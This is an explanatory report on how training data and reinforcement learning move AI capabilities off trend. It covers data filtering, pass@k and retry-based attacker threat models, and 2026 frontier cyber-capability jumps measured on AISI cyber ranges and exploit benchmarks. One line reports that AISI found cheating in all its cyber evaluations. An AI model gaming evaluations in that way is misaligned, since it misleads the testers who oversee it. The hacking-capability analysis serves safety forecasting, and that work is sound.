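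When the researchers trained the filtered models on about 300 million tokens of related scientific papers, the models took more than ten times as long to relearn the subject as models protected by earlier methods, which suppress knowledge after pretraining. But 300 million tokens is less than 0.1% of what the models had already trained on, and the researchers consider it a modest amount in absolute terms. They think an attacker's main difficulty would be finding enough good text, since the papers and questions behind the WMDP benchmarks cost more than $200,000 to assemble.

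Another of their experiments shows how a domain score can rise without any new knowledge. To confuse the models, they trained some of them on scientific papers rewritten to be false. Those models' scores on the sensitive biology questions often went up. The researchers suspect that the fake papers made the models familiar enough with biological language to guess better.

The missing knowledge also matters less when a model can look things up. In an open-book test, where each question came with a passage containing the answer, the filtered models did well. Filtering had removed facts but not the ability to read and use them. A model that scores low on a closed-book biology test could therefore improve suddenly, without further training, if someone gave it a search tool. The study is also limited to one model size and to multiple-choice and cloze questions, and it doesn't test whether a model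 could help someone do laboratory work.

### How the effect of data grows with scale

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) repeated the idea with models ranging from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. They trained some models without documents that a classifier had marked as medical. For others, they removed only the medical words and phrases from each document.

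When they removed individual tokens from the training data, their largest model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the compute. When they removed whole documents, the fraction was about 1/30. Two models with the same total compute can therefore differ greatly in a single domain. The models they trained span only a 100- to 1,000-fold range of compute, so the 7,000 figure probably relies on extending the unfiltered models' trend line below the smallest of them, which makes it less certain.

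The handicap also grew with model size, which counting domain compute does not predict. If a filter removes 99% of medical tokens at every size, domain compute falls a hundredfold, and the handicap should be a factor of 100 for small and large models alike. In the experiment, the filtered models' medical loss fell more slowly with size than the unfiltered models' loss, so the two trend lines moved apart. A forecaster predicting one group's loss from the other's would need to know both the slope and the starting point of the line being predicted.

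The training data changed the trend, but within each group medical loss still varied predictably with scale. This is what one would expect if specialized training moves a model from one smooth line to another.

The effect appeared in more than one test format. After brief training on how to answer, the filtered 1.8-billion-parameter models scored around the guessing level on two medical exams, and results on cloze tests were similar. The researchers also asked the models ordinary health questions and had another AI model grade the written replies. Models trained with token filtering answered correctly about a tenth as often as the unfiltered model. Their performance on general instructions did not drop noticeably. Of all these experiments, this one gives the best evidence that domain data changes what a model can do for a user as well as how it scores.

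### An unfair comparison or a real gain?

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues attribute the newer models' lead to an unfair comparison, because those models had preparation that the older ones lacked. Their case is strong for MMLU. The benchmark is supposed to measure knowledge, and the lead disappeared when they measured knowledge in another way.

Giving models equal practice before comparing them cannot settle whether gains from specialized training in general are off-trend or artifacts of the metric, because it removes the effect of the data by design. Suppose Google had trained PaLM on the same mathematical text as Minerva and then compared the two. They would have scored the same, since Minerva is PaLM with that training. The equal scores would show that the text caused the gain, but someone who needed a model to solve competition problems would still be much better off with Minerva than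 with the original PaLM.

A better way to judge is to test the model on something unlike its training material. The MMLU lead did not hold up under that test, and the gains from hacking-contest practice did not carry over to the simulated networks. The effect of medical text did hold up, appearing in written answers as well as exams. The result for mathematics is mixed. Practice on word problems closed a third of the gap on the hardest MATH problems, so some of what the older models learned carried over to a different kind of problem. Nobody has yet shown whether the rest of the gap reflects better mathematics or more familiar notation.

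The removal experiments support the other interpretation, that data causes real differences in ability which look off-trend only to someone who doesn't know about the data. One limitation is that leaving a subject out is not the exact reverse of adding more of it. A model may gain much more from its first thousand virology papers than from another thousand after it has read most of the literature. OpenAI's result with halved biology data is consistent with diminishing returns.

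Calling a comparison unfair can also mislead a safety tester. The Pythia models scored no better than guessing on MMLU until they were trained with three passes over about 30 million tokens of practice data. The three passes together equal about 0.03% of the 300 billion tokens in their pretraining. The original scores made for an unfair comparison of developers' skill, but they also greatly underestimated what someone could get out of the models with a little more training.

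## Does reinforcement learning add ability or raise a success rate?

Reinforcement learning is now one of the main forms of specialized training, and it complicates the choice of metric. A model can answer the same question differently each time, so its score depends on how many attempts the tester allows.

In a typical setup, the model makes 8 or 16 attempts at each training problem. A program scores each attempt 1 if the final answer is correct or the code passes every test, and 0 otherwise. Training then makes attempts that score above the average for that problem more likely and the others less likely. If every attempt fails, none scores above the average, and the model learns nothing from that problem.

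This training can produce large gains with little extra compute. Reinforcement learning for R1-Zero, an early reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, took 100,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by a single AI chip), or 3.75% of the model's pretraining compute (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025, *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*). Like Minerva's extra training, this hardly changes a model's position on an axis of total compute.

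### The number of attempts is part of the metric

Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Suppose a model solves a problem once in 100 tries. Its pass@1 is 1%, but its pass@256 is 1 − 0.99^256, or about 92%. If training raises its success rate to 60%, pass@1 rises by 59 points, but pass@256 rises by only about 8.

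| Pass@1 | Pass@16 | Pass@256 | Pass@1024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.01% | 0.2% | 2.5% | 10% |
| 1% | 15% | 92% | over 99.9% |
| 60% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

If a model's starting success rate is zero, it fails however many attempts it gets, and a rise to 60% is a leap at every k. But testers can't confirm that a rate is exactly zero, because a model with a success rate of 0.01% will fail all 256 attempts about 97% of the time.

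Correcting with a large k can also hide a real improvement in reliability. *Beyond Pass@k* (2025) points out that as k grows, pass@k approaches the share of tasks on which the model has any chance of success. At k = 256, a model that succeeds in 5% of attempts scores practically the same as one that succeeds in 60%.

Across a benchmark, pass@1 and pass@256 can move in opposite directions. Suppose a model solves each of 100 problems 5% of the time. Training raises its success rate to 80% on 70 of them and lowers it to zero on the other 30. The model's average pass@1 rises from 5% to 56%, while its pass@256 falls from nearly 100% to 70%.

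### Base models catch up

Something similar happens in practice. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared models before reinforcement learning (called "base models" in this debate) with models after it, on mathematics, programming and questions about images. For mathematics, they used open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters and six benchmarks, from GSM8K's word problems to AIME, a difficult American competition.

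The trained models did better at k = 1, but the base models overtook them on every mathematics benchmark once k reached the tens or hundreds. On the Minerva benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version at k = 128. Programming and image questions showed the same pattern. In one training run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 steadily fell.

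Yue and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning makes a model better at finding solutions it could already produce but doesn't give it new ones. The base model could solve nearly all the AIME problems that the trained model could. It also assigned high probability to the trained model's solutions, although the researchers checked this on only two problems. Distillation, which trains a model on solutions from a stronger one, raised pass@k at both small and large k, so their conclusion applies to reinforcement learning and not to specialized training in general.

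*The Invisible Leash?* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) also found that more questions went from solvable to unsolved after reinforcement learning than the reverse. If reinforcement learning only raises the success rate on questions the model could already solve, a leap in pass@1 is largely an artifact of the metric, because sampling enough answers before training would have revealed the ability.

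### Lucky guesses and longer training

One objection is that large k rewards guessing. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would have a 64% chance of including the right one. To check for this, Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems. On GSM8K, the base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of the 25 such problems it solved, and the trained model for 23 of 25. On AIME, the figures were 5 of 6 and 4 of 6, leaving out one unclear case.

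In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025), Wen and colleagues propose CoT-Pass@K as a better test of reasoning than pass@k because it also takes into account whether the reasoning is correct. After repeating the comparisons with this metric, they conclude that reinforcement learning can extend the range of problems a model can solve. Guessing probably does inflate base models' pass@k scores in mathematics, but it can't explain the programming results, because a program is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests by luck.

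Others suspected that the training was too short. In *ProRL*, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on a mixture of reasoning tasks for about 2,000 steps and 16,000 GPU-hours. As Khatri and colleagues summarize it, the model found solution strategies beyond those of its base model. Its range grew on tasks where the base model had done badly, such as puzzles made of letters on a grid.

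However, training longer on the same problems can reduce the share of test problems a model solves when given many attempts. In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model for 20 passes over about 7,500 mathematics problems. Between the fifth pass and the twentieth, average pass@1 on two difficult benchmarks rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. The table shows their results on two other benchmarks with GRPO, a widely used training algorithm.

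| Benchmark | Model | Pass@1 | Pass@16 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | Base | 64.5% | 90.8% | 96.2% |
| MATH-500 | Trained | 77.5% | 88.3% | 93.0% |
| AIME 2025 | Base | 7.4% | 26.4% | 53.3% |
| AIME 2025 | Trained | 10.8% | 26.3% | 46.7% |

AIME 2025 has only 30 problems, so the drop in pass@256 there amounts to two problems.

Chen and colleagues attribute the decline to training on problems the model can already solve. If a model solves a problem in one of eight attempts, its estimated pass@256 on that problem is already almost 100%. More training on it can't raise that figure, but it does make the model's answers less varied, so the model loses rare solutions to other problems. When the researchers trained only on problems where all eight attempts had failed, making the failed answers less likely, pass@256 rose above the base model's on the harder benchmarks.

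They also followed problems that the base model had failed 256 times in a row. During ordinary training, the model began to solve some of these, but it stopped solving a larger number of other problems. A fall in average pass@256 therefore doesn't prove that a model has learned nothing new. Some of the apparent gains may be chance, since a model with a 1% success rate on a problem will fail it 256 times in a row about 8% of the time.

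### New strategies or better use of old ones?

*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found both outcomes after training a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model and a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model on 48,000 mathematics problems. The most common result was a higher pass@1 and a lower pass@1024, especially in mathematics. But on BoxNet, a puzzle task, the Qwen model's pass@1 rose from 3.8% to 9.9% and its pass@1024 from 34% to 51%. The base model had failed about two-thirds of these puzzles even with 1,024 attempts, so it had much more room to improve than on the mathematics benchmarks.

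They also compared the strategies each model used in 16 answers to each of 240 questions. The trained Qwen model used an average of 2.66 strategies per question, compared with the base model's 3.24. Yet 12.7% of its answers used a strategy that appeared in none of the base model's answers to the same question. On one programming question, all 16 base answers compared every pair of positions directly, while 11 of the trained model's answers used a faster search.

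Sixteen answers are too few to show that a strategy is new. If the base model used a strategy in 5% of its answers, a sample of 16 would miss it 44% of the time. Cheng and colleagues also prove, in a simplified mathematical model, that training can raise or lower pass@k at large k just by changing how often a model uses the strategies it already has.

The distinction between adding ability and raising a success rate blurs in long tasks. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) applies the formula p^L to chains of reasoning. A model that gets each step right half the time completes 20 steps about once in a million attempts. If training raises the success rate per step to 90%, the model completes all 20 steps 12% of the time. Training has only made it better at steps it could already do, but in practice it can now do a task it couldn't do before.

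*Ring-Zero* (2026) reports that when a trillion-parameter model was trained with reinforcement learning, pass@1024 rose early and then levelled off, while pass@1 kept climbing. The paper interprets this as a phase of discovery followed by one of greater reliability. Some of the early rise might come from learning to present answers properly, since Chen and colleagues found that a more lenient rule for locating the final answer raised their base model's scores on every benchmark.

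Some evidence from inside models also suggests that training can build something new. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) identifies 13 features, or patterns of internal activity, whose measured link to reasoning was indistinguishable from zero early in training and clearly positive by the end. However, the growth of a feature doesn't show which problems became solvable because of it.

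### Sudden learning from zero

The clearest case of a real jump comes from tasks designed to be unfamiliar. *RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) introduces DELTA, a set of programming problems. Part of it adapts Manufactoria, an old video game in which players build factories that sort robots by the coloured tape they carry. The researchers invented a programming language for the game and wrote new puzzles, so no model could have seen the solutions.

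In one family of puzzles, the factory must accept any robot whose tape contains a given sequence of colours. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen model tried each of 100 test puzzles 128 times and failed all 12,800 attempts, so its average success rate was almost certainly below about 0.025%. Ordinary reinforcement learning on 742 training puzzles made no progress, because there were no successful attempts to reinforce.

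The researchers then gave partial credit for the share of tests that each program passed. This score rose for about 100 steps and then stalled, and the model still produced almost no complete solutions. But when they continued training this model and again rewarded only complete solutions, the success rate stayed below 1% for about 450 steps and then rose sharply to nearly 100%. Pass@128 went from 0% to 100%, so the gain remains even when the model is allowed 128 attempts.

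A rough calculation may explain why the change was so sudden. Each training step used 48 puzzles with 16 attempts at each, or 768 attempts. At a success rate of 0.01%, the model would produce one success every 13 steps on average. At 1% it would produce about 8 per step, and at 10% about 77. Each success makes later ones more likely, so the success rate can stay nearly flat for a long time and then climb steeply, without a sudden jump from one step to the next.

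It also means that measuring pass@k with a larger k could give some warning. If the success rate during the plateau were 0.5%, pass@256 would already be 72%. Partial credit is a less reliable signal. On a harder family of Manufactoria puzzles, the partial score also rose modestly and stalled, but the model never learned to solve any of them.

Difficulty alone didn't predict success either. The researchers replaced partial credit with practice on easier puzzles, followed by one of two intermediate puzzle families that were about equally hard. Practice on matching colour patterns led to near-complete mastery of the target puzzles, but practice on treating the colours as numbers did not.

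The study found a second jump when the model learned to write programs that simulate bouncing balls. Its success rate stayed near zero until about step 200, then rose to about 70%. The trained model also succeeded 60–70% of the time on combinations of features it had practised only separately, such as a moving box with gravity, where it had almost never succeeded before training. It still scored near zero on qualitatively new kinds of motion.

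### Smooth curves for averages

Khatri and colleagues found something very different in experiments that used more than 400,000 GPU-hours. They trained models on mathematics problems and measured the average success rate on 1,000 held-out problems, with 16 attempts at each. The results followed an S-curve:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

Here R(C) is the average success rate after compute C, R₀ is the starting rate and A is the ceiling. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half its total gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. For an 8-billion-parameter model, a curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours closely predicted the results up to 100,000.

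The forecasts have limits. The researchers left out roughly the first 1,500 GPU-hours when fitting the curves, because including them made the fits less stable. The ceiling also depends on training details. In one comparison, more precise arithmetic in the model's final layer raised it from 0.52 to 0.61. A forecaster therefore needs early results from the same model and training method.

Smooth gains also appear in commercial models. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) reports that pass@1 and pass@16 on the training problems rose steadily with the logarithm of the number of training steps, and that accuracy on unseen tasks also rose smoothly. Meta concludes that the model became more reliable without losing variety in its reasoning, but k = 16 is too small to rule out the losses that other researchers found at k = 256 or 1,024.

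The smooth curves and the sudden jumps are compatible because they come from different measurements. Khatri and colleagues averaged over 1,000 varied problems, while Sun and colleagues followed a family of puzzles that all require much the same strategy. If a model goes from never solving one of the 1,000 problems to always solving it, the average rises by only 0.1 percentage points. The error margin Khatri and colleagues give for the ceiling, ±0.02, is as large as 20 such jumps. If each problem has its own sudden jump and the jumps are spread out over training, the average rises smoothly, as it does when taken over many random seeds.

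Sun and colleagues argue that, for this reason, averages over mixed tasks hide the hardest problems. Mixing tasks also gives a model less practice on each hard problem, which may delay or prevent the jump.

Averaging smooths out jumps only if they happen at different times. The bouncing-ball training set had 6,000 problems in six families, and the average still jumped, probably because all the problems required code that handles collisions correctly. The average score on a benchmark of hacking tasks could jump in the same way if all the tasks depended on one missing skill.

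Cheng and colleagues' forecasts are consistent with this explanation. The team fitted curves to the first 200 steps of training, then extended the runs to 350 steps, nearly twice the compute. The predictions held up well for mathematics and the average over all benchmarks. They were less reliable for coding and planning, and individual benchmarks were less stable than the average.

### Matching k to the threat

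For an attacker who can retry freely and recognize success, testers should set k to the number of attempts the attacker can make. Someone looking for a flaw in a copy of a program on their own computer might make thousands. If the model succeeds on 1% of attempts, this attacker is almost sure to succeed already. Raising the rate to 60% mainly cuts the average number of attempts needed from 100 to fewer than two. Training that raises pass@1 but loses rare solutions could make the model less useful for such a search, as *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) argues for searches in general.

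Pass@1 is the better measure for an attacker with a single chance. A failed break-in on a live network may alert the defenders. A novice following laboratory instructions may be unable to tell good instructions from bad and may lose weeks on each failure. In the hands of these attackers, a model whose pass@1 rises from 1% to 60% becomes much more dangerous.

Average pass@1 doesn't show how successes are distributed across tasks. A score of 50% could mean that the model solves half the tasks every time, or every task half the time. An attacker who can choose the target would prefer the first model. *Beyond Pass@k* proposes reporting the share of tasks that a model solves with at least a given probability, which would distinguish the two.

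Many attacks have several stages, and retries may be possible at only some of them. Suppose an attack has five independent stages, each with a 1% success rate. With one attempt per stage, the chance of completing the attack is one in ten billion. With 256 attempts per stage, it is about 67%. If training raises each stage's success rate to 60%, an attacker with no retries completes the attack about 8% of the time. Before choosing k, testers therefore need to decide which stages an attacker could retry.

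A score of zero also needs careful interpretation, because after 256 failures in a row the true success rate could still be as high as 1.2% (the upper end of a 95% confidence range). At that rate, someone with 1,000 attempts would almost certainly succeed at least once. To show with 95% confidence that an attacker with 100 attempts has at most a 5% chance of success, testers would need about 5,800 failures in a row. Even that result would apply only to the model as tested, before any further training. Sun and colleagues' model went from no successes in 12,800 attempts to solving nearly every puzzle after several hundred more training steps.

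## Have frontier models jumped off the trend in particular domains?

Researchers can train a small open model on half the biology text or twice the code, but outsiders can't do this with a commercial model. To study frontier models, the most capable ones, they have to compare the published scores of each new release with those of earlier ones. In several of these comparisons in 2026, new models were well ahead of the trend, especially in cybersecurity.

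### Turning scores into months

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) assumes that a model's score on each benchmark follows a logistic curve, a kind of S-curve. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* gives the formula:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

Here C is the model's ability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α sets how steep the curve is. A model scores 50% when its ability equals the benchmark's difficulty. Epoch AI chooses the values that bring the predicted scores closest to the real ones, then rescales the results so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet is at 130 and GPT-5 is at 150.

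Suppose a benchmark has a difficulty of 150 and an α of 0.2.

| Ability | Predicted score |
|---|---|
| 140 | 12% |
| 150 | 50% |
| 160 | 88% |
| 170 | 98% |
| 180 | 99.8% |

A chart of accuracy would show a leap between ability scores of 140 and 160 and almost no gain after 170, although every step is 10 points of ability. The index works backwards from score to ability, which removes much of the leap that a threshold metric creates. This doesn't work near the top of the curve, where a few badly written questions affect scores more than the difference between two models does. Epoch AI notes that benchmarks with steep curves reach that stage quickly.

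To express a model's lead in months, forecasters divide its distance above the trend line by the line's yearly slope and multiply by 12. Epoch AI finds that the best score on the general index has risen 14 points a year since September 2024, so a model 7 points above the line is six months ahead.

That figure has several sources of error. A model's ability score depends on which benchmarks it happened to take. For its domain indexes, Epoch AI estimates this error by repeatedly drawing a random sample of the model's results and refitting its ability. The trend line is also uncertain, and ordinary models scatter around it. For the general index, Epoch AI combines these errors into a 90% prediction interval for the next model to take the lead. In early April 2026, the line was at 159.3 and the interval ran from 156.4 to 163.8. A new leader therefore had to score about 4.5 points above the line,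 or nearly four months ahead of it, to exceed the interval. Even if the trend had not changed, about one new leader in twenty would do so by chance.

The largest departure from trend on the general index came from the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI's o1 scored 142.7 in December 2024, when the trend line for earlier kinds of model stood at 134.3. That line rose by a little over 6 points a year, so o1 was roughly 16 months ahead. OpenAI had released o1-mini, the first model of a new and faster trend, three months earlier, but it was only about 4 points above the line and inside the 90% interval, so it looked like ordinary scatter.

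Epoch AI calculated all these scores using results up to 2026. A forecaster in September 2024 had fewer models to fit and fewer hard benchmarks. A fairer check is to refit the whole index at each release date, using only the data available then. If every new model looks like a break from the trend at release but later falls back onto it, the latest apparent break deserves little weight.

### One jump on Anthropic's index

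Anthropic ran that check on the AECI, its own version of the index. According to the system card for Claude Mythos Preview (the developer's report on the model's abilities and risks), Anthropic calculates the AECI from about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, so AECI points are not comparable with Epoch AI's. The trend line includes only Claude models that set a new high for the company, each at its best settings.

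According to Anthropic's later system card for Claude Opus 4.7, a line through the eight record-setting models up to Opus 4.6 rises by 13.6 points a year. Mythos Preview, announced on 7 April 2026, is 5.8 points above it:

12 × 5.8 / 13.6 ≈ 5.1 months ahead

Opus 4.7 came out nine days later and is only 1.0 point above the trend line. That puts it less than a month ahead of the trend, which is within the usual error.

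The estimate for Mythos Preview is much less certain than those for earlier models. Anthropic calculated error bars by refitting the index 100 times, each time with a random 80% of the benchmarks. The bars for Mythos Preview are wide because most of the benchmarks were too easy for it. Anthropic says its greatest uncertainty is the choice of benchmarks, since another reasonable selection could make the model look more or less exceptional. The choice matters most when a model's strengths are concentrated in one domain. If a model were 20 points ahead of the trend in cybersecurity and on trend elsewhere, an index with 10% of its weight on cybersecurity would put it roughly 2 points ahead overall, and one with 30% would put it 6 points ahead.

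Anthropic also calculated a slope ratio by choosing an earlier model as a breakpoint, fitting one line before it and another after it, and dividing the later slope by the earlier one. It tried three models as the breakpoint and got ratios from 1.86 to 4.3. The lowest ratio comes from placing the break at Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, where the slope rises from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year. The highest comes from placing it at Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, where the slope rises from 15.7 to 67.4 points a year.

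A single jump can produce a spread like this. For example, a company's models might gain 13.6 points a year until one lands 5.8 points above the trend line.

| Time from breakpoint to jump | Gain expected from the trend | Actual gain | Slope ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 2.3 | 8.1 | 3.6 |
| 4 months | 4.5 | 10.3 | 2.3 |
| 12 months | 13.6 | 19.4 | 1.4 |

The slope ratio is therefore a poor guide to the size of a jump, and we can't use it to tell a one-off jump from a lasting increase in pace until more models are released. The number of months ahead does not depend on the breakpoint. Anthropic reports the ratio because one threshold in its safety policy concerns the rate of progress, but acknowledges that it does not know whether the steeper slope will continue.

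Opus 4.7 fell back to the old trend line after Mythos Preview had risen above it, and Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5, released in June, describes that model's ability to do AI research as on the expected trendline. Mowshowitz argues in *Opus 4.7 Part 1* that Mythos Preview was above the trend because it was a larger model and could make use of the extra size. If so, the gain would look more ordinary plotted against training compute than against release date. Outsiders can't check this because Anthropic hasn't published the compute for each model.

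### Cybersecurity in 2026

The estimated lead in cybersecurity is larger but less precise. Epoch AI estimates a lead of 7 months for Mythos Preview, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. Its estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is about 3 months, with an interval of 1 to 5, so GPT-5.5 is off-trend too. Because the intervals overlap, the size of the gap between the two models is uncertain.

Early tests suggested that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were almost level at hacking. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests advanced models on simulated computer networks called cyber ranges. One range, The Last Ones, requires a 32-step attack that AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reports that Mythos Preview completed it in 3 of 10 runs and GPT-5.5 in 2 of 10. The article concludes that the head start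 promised to defenders was disappearing.

Those runs used an early checkpoint of Mythos Preview. AISI later received a newer one, closer to the model that Anthropic's partners were using. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that the newer checkpoint completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 runs, compared with 3 of 10 for GPT-5.5. The newer checkpoint was also the first model to complete a second range, Cooling Tower, which it did in 3 of 10 runs. AISI warns that its estimates can change noticeably with a new version of the same model, even without a new release.

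Ten runs per model are too few for a firm comparison. If two equally capable models had 9 successes between them in 20 runs, chance alone would produce a split of 6 to 3 or wider more than a third of the time. Epoch AI's estimate is stronger because it draws on many benchmarks, including several with hundreds of tasks.

Some of those benchmarks had stopped being informative. Anthropic ran 35 challenges from Cybench, a public set of hacking-contest problems, and Mythos Preview solved each one in all ten attempts. On the logistic curve, a perfect score is compatible with any ability far above the benchmark's difficulty.

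Much of the gap that Epoch AI found came from tests with more room for improvement, such as ExploitBench and ExploitGym. Even on these tests, the highest possible score may be below 100%. ExploitGym's developers estimated that only 60–70% of its 898 software flaws allow the full attack the benchmark requires. Epoch AI therefore treats 65% as a perfect score, and reports similar results with any cap of 50% or more.

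The jump is also hard to attribute to all-or-nothing scoring, because Mythos Preview made large gains on tests that give partial credit. ExploitBench awards credit for each of 16 levels of control over the target, and AISI's ranges count the steps completed. However, the benchmarks in the combined index allow different numbers of attempts. Most use pass@1, but one of Anthropic's counts a success in any of 8 attempts and one of OpenAI's uses pass@12, so the index has no single value of k.

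Tests that separated these two models may not separate their successors. Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) cites Stanford's AI Index, according to which evaluations meant to stay difficult for years "are saturated in months". Cheating can also inflate scores if testers don't catch it, and AISI reported in July that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

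### Finding flaws and exploiting them

Epoch AI separates two skills an attacker needs. Vulnerability discovery means finding a weakness in software, and exploit development means turning a known weakness into a working attack. Most of the benchmarks in its cyber index test exploit development, so the 7-month estimate applies mainly to that skill.

Anthropic's own tests also point to a large gain in exploit development. Opus 4.6 had exploited a set of flaws in the Firefox browser only twice in several hundred attempts. Anthropic turned the task into a test with 250 trials, in which Mythos Preview succeeded very reliably. Nearly all of its successes used the same two flaws, whichever flaw Anthropic had given it as a starting point, so the trials mostly measured whether it could exploit those two. Anthropic therefore repeated the test without them, and Mythos Preview still did better than earlier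 models. Across both versions of the test, it used four different flaws, compared with one for Opus 4.6.

The evidence of a jump is much weaker for discovery. Every public benchmark for finding flaws in source code was saturated, so Epoch AI counted the serious vulnerabilities that 21 organizations disclosed. The count was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April 2026 and 262% above it in May. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports a June total of about 1,500, more than 3.5 times the highest monthly figure before Mythos Preview.

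But far more people were looking for flaws. Anthropic had given selected companies early access to Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing, a programme to secure important software, and offered up to $100 million in usage credits. Older models might have found many of the same flaws with that much effort. AISLE, a startup, says that even some small open models can recognize several of the flaws Anthropic used to demonstrate Mythos Preview. In curl, heavily checked software that other AI tools had already examined, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it was better than those tools.

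Companies that used Mythos Preview were more positive about it. Mozilla judged it as good as elite security researchers, though it found no new kinds of flaw. Epoch AI concludes that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws, and that Mythos Preview's main advantages are that it raises fewer false alarms and better identifies which flaws are serious.

Repeated attempts may explain part of this. Many copies of a model can search the same code at once, so a better model may save money and checking time but add few new discoveries. To measure a jump in discovery, testers would have to give an older and a newer model the same budget and the same unexamined code.

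### Doubling times for hacking tasks

AISI measures progress in a different unit, the time a human expert would need for a task. It has timed experts on more than a third of the tasks in its main cyber test set and uses estimates for the rest. AISI uses a model's success rates to calculate the model's time horizon, which is the length of task it can complete 80% of the time.

In November 2025, AISI estimated that the longest time horizon was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026, it had shortened its estimate to 4.7 months for the period since late 2024. If the best model today can handle 30-minute tasks, the best model a year from now would handle tasks of about 85 minutes at the earlier rate and nearly three hours at the revised one.

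Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* calls these some of the largest jumps in cyber ability since the institute began testing. AISI could not tell whether the jumps were an isolated break or the start of a faster trend, and it had published no newer estimate of the doubling time by late October.

Refitting a trend line to include new models can also hide the fact that they were ahead of the earlier trend. Models that were ahead of the 8-month trend in the winter helped to produce the 4.7-month trend in February. If AISI added Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 to the fit, the new line would move towards them too. To judge whether a gain was surprising, testers have to compare it with the forecast made before the model appeared.

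AISI's tests were too easy to measure how far the two models exceeded the trend. Only six tasks take an expert eight hours or more. Mythos Preview completed all six every time, and GPT-5.5 completed five of them every time. Because there are no tasks that the models regularly fail, the upper limit on their time horizons is very uncertain. The earlier trend is better supported, since the 4.7-month estimate stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any one model is left out.

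The test budget matters even more. AISI limited models to 2.5 million tokens per task to keep its results comparable over time. Its *More compute, more capability* reports that raising the limit to 50 million tokens increased the best models' time horizon from roughly 2 hours to 14. Without any change to the models, this added 2.8 doublings, or 13 months of progress at the 4.7-month rate, so a change in the test budget can outweigh a 7-month lead.

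The larger budget also makes the trend steeper, because newer models make better use of extra tokens. For models released over the previous year, the slope is about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. If the same correction applied to a trend with a doubling time of 4.7 months, the doubling time would fall to about 2.9 months. Part of an apparent break from the trend might then be a faster trend that didn't show up at the smaller budget.

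Even a well-measured average gives little information about performance on particular tasks. *Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling* finds that new models can complete tasks that earlier models could not, and that these tasks are hard to predict. It also finds that 20 short runs can be enough to distinguish one generation of models from the next. A test this small may therefore show that a model has improved without showing which attacks it can now carry out.

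### Later models

Mythos 5, released in June 2026, was modestly better at cyber tasks than Mythos Preview. On CyScenarioBench, which counts complete attacks in simulated scenarios, it succeeded in 36.7% of runs, compared with 29.2% for Mythos Preview and 16.6% for Claude Opus 4.8. A gain of this size fits two months of ordinary progress after a one-off jump better than it fits a lasting fourfold increase in pace, although one pair of models can't rule out a smaller lasting increase.

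Open-weight models have followed within months. AISI found that GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released in June, performed like closed models that were 4 to 7 months older. In October, Epoch AI estimated that GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, was 6 to 7 months behind the best closed models in cybersecurity. A lag in months is hard to interpret around a jump. A model only slightly better than those of March and one almost as good as Mythos Preview would both be matched to early April, even though the second could be much more useful to an attacker.

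### A jump in one domain does not reveal its cause

Anthropic attributes Mythos Preview's cyber abilities to general gains in code, reasoning and autonomy, although a cybersecurity score far above trend looks like the result of training on hacking. It attributes the bend in its general index to specific advances that human researchers made without much help from AI. Anthropic interviewed the people involved and told external reviewers more about the advances, but it has not published the details, which it describes as research-sensitive.

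Mythos Preview was about 5 months ahead on Anthropic's general index and about 7 months ahead on Epoch AI's cyber index. Five months is well inside the cyber estimate's 3-to-13-month interval, so the cyber lead might be little more than the general lead. This comparison is rough because the two indexes use different benchmarks and different sets of models.

The same comparison gives the opposite result for GPT-5.5. It scored 158.7 on Epoch AI's general index in April, when the trend line was at 160.1, so it was about a month behind. GPT-5.5 Pro, a stronger version, was about a month ahead. Neither matches the 3-month lead in cybersecurity, but the errors are large enough that the difference could be due to chance.

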